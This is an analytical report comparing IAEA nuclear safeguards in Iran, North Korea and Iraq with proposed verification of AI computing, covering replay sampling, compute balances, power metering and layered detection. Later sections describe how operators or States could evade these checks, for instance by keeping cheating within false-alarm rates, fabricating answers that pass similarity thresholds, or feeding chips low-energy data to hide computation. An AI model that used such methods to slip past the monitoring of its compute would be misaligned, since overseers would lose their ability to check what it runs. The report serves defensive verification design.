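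Iran had also sent no accounting reports or updated design information for any facility between the attacks and 3 September, according to another IAEA report (2025). On 9 September, Iran agreed in Cairo to a procedure for resuming inspections, but it declared the procedure terminated on 20 November. Inspectors did return to the undamaged facilities, and Newsday reported that by February 2026 they had visited each at least once, except a power plant under construction at Karun.

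On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped a second time. Since then inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They went in early June and, according to the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), again in mid-September. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that in November the IAEA still did not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex targeted in June 2025.

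Iran and Western governments disagree about whether inspections are possible. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks. Its ambassador had earlier called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle and has long been ready to return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's fear of attack is reasonable after two bombing campaigns, but it does not explain why Iran has sent no written account of its uranium, which it could write without anyone entering a damaged building.

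### Withdrawal as a common failure mode

Before June 2025 the IAEA had several sources of information about Iran's nuclear material and equipment. Most of them needed the same thing, which was Iran's cooperation:

| Source of information | What it requires | Position in Iran in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting reports | The State sends them | No report on the bombed sites since June 2025 |
| Inspections | The State gives access and the site is safe | Only Bushehr since February 2026 |
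| Design information | The State sends it and inspectors check it | Updated for Bushehr, missing for the Isfahan enrichment plant |
| Monitors on centrifuge production | The State leaves them in place | Iran removed them in June 2022 |
| Commercial satellite images | A clear view from above | They still show damage and traffic, but not what is underground |

Multiplying the miss rates of the first four would treat them as independent, but a single decision or a war can end them all. Suppose three measures each miss 10% of diversions independently, so that together they miss 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance that all three stop before the diversion. The chance of missing it becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1%, about fifty times as high. Lowering the miss rate of any of the three would barely change that figure.

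This failure is obvious, unlike a well-forged dummy item, because reports stop arriving and inspectors cannot get in. The IAEA knows immediately that it can no longer monitor the material, but not what happens to it next. The stock of 60% uranium amounts to only about 650 kg of uranium hexafluoride, light enough for a lorry or two even with its containers. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of this uranium, but they do not show what the vehicles carry. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels in February 2026. Grossi said in March that the IAEA believed much of the stock was at Isfahan, but the Agency cannot verify its size, composition or location. It normally checks such material every month, and by late November it had not done so for 17 months.

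Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for the whole stock. If Iran showed them all 440.9 kg, they could confirm the total by measuring it. If some was missing, they would have to decide whether the bombs had destroyed or buried it or someone had removed it. One SQ is about 9.5% of the stock, so an uncertainty of that size about losses in the rubble would be enough to hide the material for a bomb.

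North Korea had already shown how quickly a State can end monitoring. From 1994 the IAEA watched its frozen reactor and reprocessing plant with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. In less than two weeks in December 2002, North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in 2006. Dual C/S would not have helped, since the same people could disable both devices.

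A State that expects inspectors to catch it does better to withdraw and expel them first if the penalty for doing so is lighter than the penalty for being caught. Carlson and colleagues explain that the Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council. In Iran's case it did so on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments defended the delay as a chance for Iran to cooperate. The Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran, but Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any sanctions, according to ABC News in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). This suggests that the penalty for refusing access is light, although Iran is an imperfect example because the inspections stopped when other States attacked it.

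The outcome also fits neither of the usual categories, detection and miss. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. This warning did not accuse Iran of diversion or clear it. A planner should therefore also estimate the probability that inspectors can reach no conclusion, and decide beforehand how other States would respond to that result.

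### Figures from routine work

Cases like these are rare compared with the volume of routine inspection. According to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016), the Agency had about 200,000 SQs of nuclear material under safeguards in 2015 and carried out 2,118 inspections, 623 checks of facility designs and 64 visits under additional protocols. The visits under additional protocols made up 2.3% of the total, so most fieldwork still took place in the kinds of places Iraq had let inspectors go before 1991. These counts leave out the analysis of images and other information at headquarters. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

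These totals measure effort, not how often a seal or camera gave an inconclusive result or how often inspectors then had to remeasure material. Those figures would help test whether devices fail independently. Suppose inspectors evaluated 1,000 pairs of devices and each device gave an inconclusive result 3% of the time. If the failures were independent, both devices would fail in about one pair. Ten double failures would be strong evidence of a shared cause, such as a common power supply. But the test would cover only failures that inspectors can detect.

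The IAEA can draw the broader conclusion about a State only after it has addressed every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency it has found. For 2015 it drew that conclusion for 67 States. For another 54 States with an additional protocol, its evaluation was unfinished, so its finding covered only declared material. Its finding for Iran was limited in the same way. It could draw no conclusion about North Korea, where it carried out no safeguards. Iraq's record before 1991 shows that a finding limited to declared material can be correct while a State runs a large secret programme.

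### Why past detections give no reliable rate

In Iraq, Libya and Iran, outsiders revealed the main undeclared work before the IAEA did, while in North Korea the IAEA's samples exposed the false declaration. A miss rate based on these four cases is almost useless, because three misses in four give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%, even if the cases are treated as independent. The cases also took place under different rules. Routine environmental sampling and the additional protocol came after Iraq, partly because of it, so a miss rate from the 1980s may not apply to a State where inspectors have both.

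The larger problem is that nobody can count the violations that remain secret, which would bias a frequentist estimate even with hundreds of known cases. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and they solve it by making two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Suppose inspectors had found four secret programmes and foreign governments had found five, with two on both lists, for a total of seven. Inspectors would then have found 40% of the programmes that governments found. If the two searches were independent, inspectors would also have found 40% of all programmes, so there would be ten in total and three would still be secret.

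The IAEA's searches and those of governments are not independent. Governments pass tips to the IAEA, and both study satellite images, so they tend to find the same programmes and miss the same ones. This increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate of undiscovered programmes too low. If the two lists were identical, the estimate would be zero, however many undiscovered programmes there were.

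Deterred diversions also can't be counted, because a State that considers diverting plutonium and decides against it leaves nothing to record. Iraq, Libya and Iran did most of their secret work with undeclared material, perhaps because accountancy made safeguarded material unattractive, or perhaps because they had little suitable material under safeguards to divert. Iraq's crash programme is some evidence for deterrence, since Iraq turned to its safeguarded fuel only when it was preparing for war and had less reason to fear discovery.

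### Whether outsiders can judge the system

Critics argue that outsiders cannot tell whether safeguards are adequate without open standards and results. Bytchkov and Cooley made this complaint about State-level approaches, which remain internal, and it applies to results too. The full implementation report for 2015 was restricted, and the Director General asked the Board to release only the statement of conclusions, with its background and summary. Those parts include the IAEA's conclusions about groups of States, but not how likely it was to have detected a violation in any of them.

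The IAEA's defenders have two good arguments for secrecy. Safeguards agreements oblige it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and States might share less if they expected details of their plants to be published. Iran, for example, complained to the IAEA in November 2026 about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and insisted on confidentiality. Publishing details about weak points would also help a State evade inspectors. The Agency is still supervised, because the governments on the Board receive the full report.

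These replies justify withholding the details of a plant or an inspection plan. They are much weaker reasons for withholding totals from past years, such as how many C/S results were inconclusive and how often inspectors resolved them by remeasuring. Such totals would not help a State choose a target. The Board can also release sensitive findings quickly, as it did when it made the IAEA's detailed report on Iran of 4 June 2026 public six days later.

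## Sampling and accounting for AI computing

Several researchers have proposed checking AI development much as the IAEA checks nuclear material. Compute verification means checking how companies and governments use AI chips, where the chips are, and whether declarations about them are true. No international body does this yet, so there are no inspection data, and the log sizes, capacities and error rates in the worked examples below are illustrative.

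In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools, gives examples of claims to check, including that a data centre is serving a specific model that has passed agreed tests and that training follows agreed code and data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists rules that rival States might adopt, such as an approved list of models and a ban on certain uses, for example fraud. Cankaya, a researcher at the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that checking only totals, such as the number of operations used for training, would not be enough to stop covert work.

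Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate States. Krawec rates a shared database of news, research papers and shipping information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. A confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, the counterpart of a nuclear plant's inventory list, is rated low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. Such a report would supply only part of a compute balance, the counterpart of the material balance, because it would list the chips but not what they computed.

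The idea of sampling chips dates to at least 2023, when Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional snapshots of the models they train and that inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the owner's training records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a simpler check for American export controls, in which inspectors read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. It also describes how non-working replicas with copied serial numbers could defeat this check. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, in a scheme that used such replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. Reading more serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works.

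### Replaying a random sample

Replay means rerunning a random part of a logged workload to check whether it matches the declaration. In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps copy all the data entering or leaving a group of AI servers and turn it into hashes, short strings that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the corresponding data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. These computers repeat the computation and compare the results. The machine that does the heavy calculation never receives the operator's claimed answer, so it cannot copy it.

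Suppose a log has 100,000 segments, of which 100 break the rules. Replaying 2,277 random segments gives a 90% chance of selecting at least one bad one, by the formula inspectors use for containers. If replaying a bad segment reveals the violation only half the time, and errors are independent between segments, the detection probability falls to 68%. If instead a single shared fault has a 50% chance of making every replay miss, the detection probability is 45%. Replaying about 4,550 segments restores it to 90% when errors are independent, but with the shared fault, even replaying the entire log would not raise it above 50%.

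Published sample sizes mostly rest on favourable assumptions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), on AI agents that use software tools, treats each replay as an independent trial. Under its formula, about 4,600 clean replays show with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of outputs would fail. Cankaya's tables assume that every check finds a flaw if there is one. One example uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative to replay that shows a computation ran as claimed without revealing the data. In a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 chips set aside for proofs could check about 11,000 of them. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

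That still leaves room for 4.8 million bad requests a day, which is the full-time work of 56 chips if all requests are equally demanding. Whether this matters depends on what the agreement limits. Cankaya points out that the sample needed to bound the *share* of bad work does not grow with the amount of computing. But a limit on the size of a training run is a fixed *amount*, like a significant quantity, so the sample must grow with the log. If the log grew to a million segments and still contained 100 bad ones, the verifier would have to replay 22,763 segments.

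Shorter segments reduce the computing needed for sampling. If each segment in the first example were ten times as long, the log would have 10,000 segments, ten of them bad, and the verifier would need to replay 2,057. Replaying them would take nine times as much computing. Cankaya therefore prefers to replay individual forward passes, the calculations by which a model produces its next piece of text.

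### What must be true of the log

These figures are meaningful only if the log is complete, as with the operator's list at a nuclear plant. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, then requiring the operator to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. This catches an operator who omits a job that sent data through the monitored link. The paper leaves secret data centres out of scope. The method also cannot reveal a job whose results leave by another route, so Cankaya's design adds guards, shielding and monitoring of who carries what in and out.

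The operator must also use the hashes to commit to the log before learning which segments the verifier will pick, as with the mailbox at fuel plants. The selection must be unpredictable, and the data must remain available until the verifier asks for them. Under Cankaya's rules, an operator who cannot produce data that match a selected hash fails the check. Without such a rule, an operator who cheated could delete incriminating files and claim that a disk had failed.

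Someone also has to decide how to divide the traffic into segments. A reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's design posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, worried that the operator would control too much, including how data is grouped and how workloads are linked to hashes. Cankaya's paper says that both sides would have to agree on a fixed scheme for grouping the data, but does not specify one.

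### Whether honest work can be reproduced

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips split each sum among thousands of small processors, and the order can depend on the software, the number of chips and how many requests the system handles at once. Rerunning a computation may therefore give a result that differs from the original, even if the operator reported the original honestly.

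One critic in the LessWrong thread argued that exact replay demands far more than the design implies, because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software breaks it, and any update may too. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep revalidating it, and this burden would fall on honest and forbidden work alike, which would push both towards unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that the same setup normally gives identical results for inference (running a finished model), and that the exceptions come from operations that can finish in a different order each time. An operator would need to record the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the work is divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training.

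Training is harder to sample because each step starts from the result of the one before. A verifier can still replay selected steps if intermediate states are saved, as in Proof-of-Learning, an existing method described in *OVIG* (2026). The critic therefore went too far in concluding that a verifier has no efficient way to sample training. *OVIG* does find exact replay difficult to deploy in training systems tuned for speed, and its own method accepts small differences, up to a boundary set by experiment. A cheat can exploit this tolerance by aiming for results just inside the boundary. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

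*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) shows how much a margin can let through. The system it tested answers quiz questions in varying words, so the checker compared meanings and accepted an answer if it was close enough to the reruns. The chosen threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to a different question. But when an attacker made up an answer to the same question, the checker accepted it in 27 of 29 trials, even with five reruns each. More reruns would not have helped, because they only measure the difference in meaning more precisely, and that difference was already below the threshold. A threshold calculated separately for each execution caught 19 of the 29 made-up answers without rejecting any honest ones. The best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers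 caught 9.

### False alarms

Counting one mismatch as detection works only if honest segments almost never fail to match. Suppose one honest segment in 10,000 fails, perhaps because of a hardware error. Among 2,277 replays, an honest operator has a 20% chance of at least one mismatch. If one in 1,000 fails, the chance is 90%, the same as the chance of selecting a real violation in the example. To keep false alarms to about 3% of audits at that higher rate, the verifier could raise an alarm only at six or more mismatches. Detection would then fall from 90% to about 31%, even if every bad segment replayed failed to match.

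A cheating operator could exploit this. The critic in the LessWrong thread suggested that an operator might stay within the normal error rate until the verifier gets so used to false alarms that it dismisses anomalies. Cankaya acknowledges the problem and proposes extensive testing to learn what causes false alarms, then an agreed series of steps, each revealing more information, to determine whether a mismatch came from error or malice. The critic found this part of the design the least developed, and pointed out that the detector's error rate limits how well any procedure can attribute blame.

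The severity depends on what the verifier is checking. An exact replay of inference should seldom fail by accident, and repeating it on different hardware will expose a mistake made during the replay. A mistake made in the original run stays in the log, so every replay will fail to match it. To judge whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, Cankaya would use "inspector agents", AI programs that read the reconstructed work, but nobody has shown that their false alarm rate is low enough.

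### What a matching replay proves

Replay is central to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this course, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, network taps and replay would help show that monitored chips run approved models and do not train new ones.

In the debate that followed in 2026, critics pointed out that a match proves that the declared program ran but not that the rules allowed it, since a replay can reproduce training traffic just as well as inference traffic. Plan A's defenders answer that the agreement would list approved models and code, and that the verifier would check each replayed program against those lists. This resolves the objection for inference, but an agreement that permits some training would still need a rule for telling allowed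 programs from forbidden ones.

Replaying the work on hardware that the verifier trusts might leak the operator's trade secrets and its customers' messages, but the verifier has no reason to trust results from hardware that only the operator trusts. Cankaya proposes using at least three systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and they would release a result only if they agreed. As with dual C/S, the systems would need parts from separate suppliers and little shared code.

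Dividing the work into shorter segments can greatly reduce the computing needed for replay. Suppose 0.1% of segments are bad and replay takes ten times as much computing as the original work. With 100,000 segments, replaying 2,277 of them uses 23% of the original computing. If the same work is divided into ten million segments, 2,303 replays are enough, and they use 0.23%. Cankaya's target for the whole verification system is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

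### A compute balance

An operator can hide work in two ways, which resemble diversion into D and diversion into MUF. It can disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one, and replay is meant to catch that. Or it can leave the job out of the log and claim that the chips were idle. To catch this, a verifier could draw up a balance:

unaccounted computing = capacity − declared use − declared idle capacity

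Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second and by the number of seconds in the period. The verifier would need its own evidence of how long the chips were idle, or the operator could bring the balance to zero by declaring more idle time. Cankaya suggests simulating how much of the hardware the declared work should have occupied and comparing this with the actual output.

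A site with roughly 32,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, has a capacity of 10²⁷ operations a year. If the standard deviation of the balance is 5% of capacity, or 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations is only a fifth of a standard deviation. A test with a 5% false alarm probability would detect the run only about 7% of the time. For 95% detection, the verifier would have to reduce the standard deviation to 0.3% of capacity. Large reprocessing plants pose the same difficulty.

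If the 5% uncertainty came from separate errors on each of the 32,000 chips, the errors would largely cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.03%, and the hidden run would stand out clearly. But a wrong assumption about how efficiently the software uses the chips affects all of them at once, so that error would not cancel.

The operator can also choose how large the error is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how large it can get when the verifier relies on an electricity meter. On NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip, the energy an operation uses depends heavily on the number format and the data. In the format the paper assumes was declared, an operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A verifier who cannot see the data has to allow for the higher figure. An operator who feeds the chip data that takes little energy to process, such as zeros,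 therefore saves up to 1.09 picojoules per operation without arousing suspicion. A hidden operation can use as little as about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation can free enough energy for two hidden ones.

The other limit is time, since hidden work has to fit into whatever the declared work leaves free. Combining the two limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format.) Perhaps no real schedule reaches this upper bound, but in a test they hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy allowed for honest work.

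Better information narrows the gap:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from replaying it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work resembles one of two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

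The figure drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues report that no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at about 1. They measured single chips and did not extend the result to a whole data centre. If the best figure applied to the site in the example, it would leave room for 5.9 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, equivalent to nearly six runs of 10²⁵.

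The calculation also depends on the declared work having run, which replay has to establish. A fault that lets an operator declare work it never did would therefore weaken both checks. The operator could declare an extra 10²⁵ operations, use that computing time for something else, and still have a balance of zero.

### What would play the part of a significant quantity

AI has no agreed equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Cankaya asks what scale of evasion would matter, whether it would take one covert training run or several, and how to count inference, but leaves these questions open. The obvious candidate is a number of operations in a single training run. An American executive order for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But that threshold was used to decide who had to report, and nobody has settled how many operations could make a dangerous model.

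A number of hidden chips might serve better, because inspectors can count chips. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million NVIDIA H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection.

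The closest thing to conversion time is how long such chips would take to complete a forbidden run. If each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the times are:

| Hidden chips | Run of 10²⁵ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 3 months |
| 1.5 million | 5 hours | 2 days |

The time in the bottom row is unrealistically short, because training proceeds in steps and adding chips eventually stops speeding it up. Like the IAEA's conversion times, the times in the table are also based on everything else being ready. The table still suggests that a verifier would need to find a large hidden stock of chips before anyone switched it on. At a declared site with 30,000 chips, an annual balance would come far too late. Weekly balances would give earlier warning of a run squeezed into ten days but would do little against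 one spread thinly over the year, as with plutonium.

### Where the comparison breaks down

If inspectors measure plutonium badly, they can measure it again months later because the material is still there. A computation leaves no such stock. Inspectors can recount the chips, but the chips look the same whatever they have been doing. A finished model also remains, but it may sit on a drive that the verifier never sees. The log is therefore important in a way that no nuclear ledger is. The verifier can return to old work, with better software, only while the operator keeps the data behind the hashes. Cankaya counts this ability to recheck as an advantage, since a cheat has to guess what future checks will look for.

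Software changes much faster than chemical plants do, and an estimate of how efficiently a program uses its chips may be out of date after the next update. A verifier therefore could not rely on years of paired measurements, as the IAEA does, and would have to keep testing its replay methods on new code.

The quantity that matters also changes. Computing, unlike plutonium, becomes more potent each year, because better methods let AI developers reach the same ability with less of it. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep the same ability out of reach. At the site in the example, the chance of detecting a hidden run at the limit would then drop from 64% to 8%, even if the measurements were just as good. Plan A tries to slow this decline by restricting research on better methods, because such methods spread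 to secret projects while chips do not. Neither replay nor a balance can enforce that restriction at places outside the log.

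## Independent layers and evasion paths in AI compute verification

Replay and a compute balance cover only the chips whose work the log records. A State could try to defeat those checks at a declared data centre, or it could use chips that the verifier does not know about. Researchers therefore propose collecting several kinds of evidence at once. As with seals and cameras, each kind adds less the more often it misses the same violations as the others.

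### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI work, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. It starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations and divides the verifier's task into four subgoals: confirming that declared work ran as declared, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips.

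A layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Current chips are probably not secure enough, and replacing them would be expensive |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
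| Analog sensors | Separate devices measure power use and similar quantities, and trusted computers rerun some of the work | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get regular, protected chances to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well staff can lie |
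| National intelligence | States use their own agents, intercepts and computer intrusions | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", meaning that the layers use different methods and rest on different assumptions. They argue that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone. They sorted the methods into groups that overlap as little as possible, but they did not estimate how often two layers would miss the same violation. They also give no detection probability for any single layer or for all six combined.

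Baker and colleagues put the overall detection probability at roughly that of the weakest subgoal, because a State needs to defeat only one subgoal and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. They mention correlation only for a State that spreads small violations over several subgoals.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each layer detects 40% of violations of one subgoal. The chance that at least one of the six detects a violation is then:

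| How the layers fail | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| All six independently | 95% |
| The three hardware layers together and the three human layers together | 64% |
| All six together | 40% |

Some dependence between layers helps the verifier. A State that wants to defeat the security of its chips needs people who can find or create a weakness, and any of them might talk. The human layers are therefore more likely to detect a violation if it requires tampering with the hardware. Baker and colleagues make this point but don't quantify it.

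The effect depends heavily on how many people the State has to trust. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If a violation needed that many people, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the verifier would have a 94% chance of hearing about it. If the State needed only 20 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the verifier's chance would fall to 2%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could take over more of the work and leave fewer potential witnesses.

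### Two hardware schemes with shared foundations

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues multiply probabilities. In their example, a State has a 20% chance of getting round one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting round another, which gives it a 1% chance of getting round both. They state that the two mechanisms must be fully independent. Without that condition, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

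Harack and colleagues also describe two ways for a State to prove that its data centres follow the rules without revealing its secrets. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that lets outsiders confirm which program ran without seeing the data. The other uses network devices that record commitments to all the traffic, much like the hashes in Cankaya's design. They suggest running both in parallel as independent mechanisms with "different roots of trust", meaning each relies on different hardware to guarantee its results.

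By their own account, however, both schemes depend on cryptographic commitments, hardware inspection and monitoring, very strong security, and a neutral data centre that the parties build and check together. A fault in that data centre could let forbidden work pass both schemes. If such a fault accounts for one percentage point of each scheme's evasion chance in their example, and the remaining weaknesses are independent, the chance of evading both rises from 1% to 1.8%.

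Researchers disagree about how well the human layers would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and point to strong precedents. Harack and colleagues think whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. There, a State can hide the work from anyone likely to talk, choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

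The nuclear record supports the more cautious view. Iraq's secret programme had a large workforce, but the defector who described its calutrons came forward too late for timely detection. The 94% in the example above is also probably too high for a secret State project, because it treats each person's decision as independent, whereas a threat to all the staff would silence them together.

### Applying the dual C/S test

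Dual C/S requires two functionally independent devices with no shared tampering or failure mode. The following table asks the same of five pairs of AI layers, judging by how Baker and colleagues describe them:

| Pair of layers | Same chip maker? | Same host government? | Same staff? | Same cryptography? | Same data source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features and network taps | Partly | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Partly |
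| Network taps and analog sensors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Partly |
| On-chip features and whistleblowers | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Analog sensors and national intelligence | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

No two layers are fully independent. Whistleblowers and interviews are close to a single layer, because both rely on the same people, who face the same threats. Sensors and national intelligence come closest to being independent. Intelligence agencies can work without the host's cooperation, but the host's security services will try to stop them, and the agencies' human sources may be the same staff who could tamper with the sensors.

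A network tap and a power sensor record different things, but the verifier compares both with the same declaration. To interpret either record, the verifier also needs to know how the chips behave, and a dishonest chip maker could supply false specifications. The verifier can rely less on those specifications by testing the chips against known ones or by taking a sample of the chips apart and scanning them.

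Both layers also send their data to trusted computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could hide a violation from both, however different the taps and sensors are. Baker and colleagues suggest running the analysis on machines from several suppliers, so that a flaw deliberately built into one would produce conflicting results.

Layers can also interfere with each other, and simply adding them up ignores this. A network tap is useful only if it can read the traffic, but confidential computing may encrypt data as it moves between chips. The operator would then have to release the keys under strict limits or turn the feature off during normal work. Better security at AI companies would also make it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to learn what goes on there.

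### A flaw in shared mathematics

Two devices can come from different factories and run different software but rely on the same cryptographic algorithm, so a weakness in that algorithm could affect both. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses.

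The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses matter for any verification scheme. More generally, if two devices sign their records with the same algorithm, someone who learns to forge its signatures can make false records from both look genuine. Buying the devices from separate suppliers does not prevent this, and neither does testing each one for manufacturing faults. Unlike a power cut, the failure would be silent, because the verifier would keep receiving records with valid signatures.

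A designer can reduce the risk by having each device sign every record with two algorithms that rest on different mathematics, so a forger has to break both. The devices also need a way to change algorithms later. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, but Baker and colleagues point out that owners usually cannot repair a security flaw built into a chip's hardware.

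The two companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods, which gives defenders time to act. But in an agreement between rival States, one side could learn of a weakness in the shared cryptography before the other and exploit it in the meantime.

### Two routes to a forbidden result

Verifiers can apply the IAEA's acquisition path analysis to a forbidden training run. On one route, the State secretly uses a declared data centre, and on the other it uses undeclared chips. The following detection probabilities are invented for illustration:

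| Where the verifier puts its effort | Hidden use of a declared data centre | Undeclared chips | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at declared data centres | 98% | 40% | 40% |
| Spread more evenly | 90% | 60% | 60% |

A State that knows the detection probability for each route will take the route with the lower one. The verifier cannot multiply the two routes' miss rates, because the State needs only one route to succeed. Moving effort to the search for undeclared chips raises the guaranteed detection probability from 40% to 60%, even though the miss rate at declared data centres rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%. An inspector who looked only at results from declared sites would wrongly conclude that the plan had become worse.

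If the State would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, only the 60% plan deters it. But hidden chips may be slower and more expensive to use. If that halved the value of success, the original plan would also deter the State. The guaranteed figure is cautious because it doesn't account for these drawbacks.

The 40% may combine several chances of detection. Suppose the verifier has a 20% chance of noticing that the State has acquired the chips and a 25% chance of noticing the site that houses them. If misses at the two steps are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.80 × 0.75, or 40%. If the misses overlap as much as possible, perhaps because one secret organisation handles both steps, it falls to 25%.

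Redundancy is also harder on this route. At a declared data centre, the verifier can install taps and sensors and replay logged work, but it cannot attach anything to chips it has not found. One proposal is to build AI chips that stop working properly unless the verifier regularly renews a licence. Baker and colleagues accept that this only partly adds to the other layers, because the verifier must first find the chip factories and the older chips without this feature, probably through satellite images and non-technical means. Scher and Thiergart compare physical inspections with chips that report their own location, and conclude that both depend on a secure supply chain. Both methods can fail if chips leak out of that chain unnoticed.

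### Splitting a violation between the routes

A State can also split the forbidden work between routes. Suppose one test compares capacity with declared use at known data centres, and another compares the number of chips made with the number located. Each has normally distributed errors, a 5% false alarm probability and a 90% chance of detecting the violation if all of it takes place on the route that test covers. If the State puts half on each route, each test has only a 43% chance of detecting its half. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that at least one detects the violation is 67%. Splitting reduces the chance of detection much less when inspectors check a random sample of items than when they test a total.

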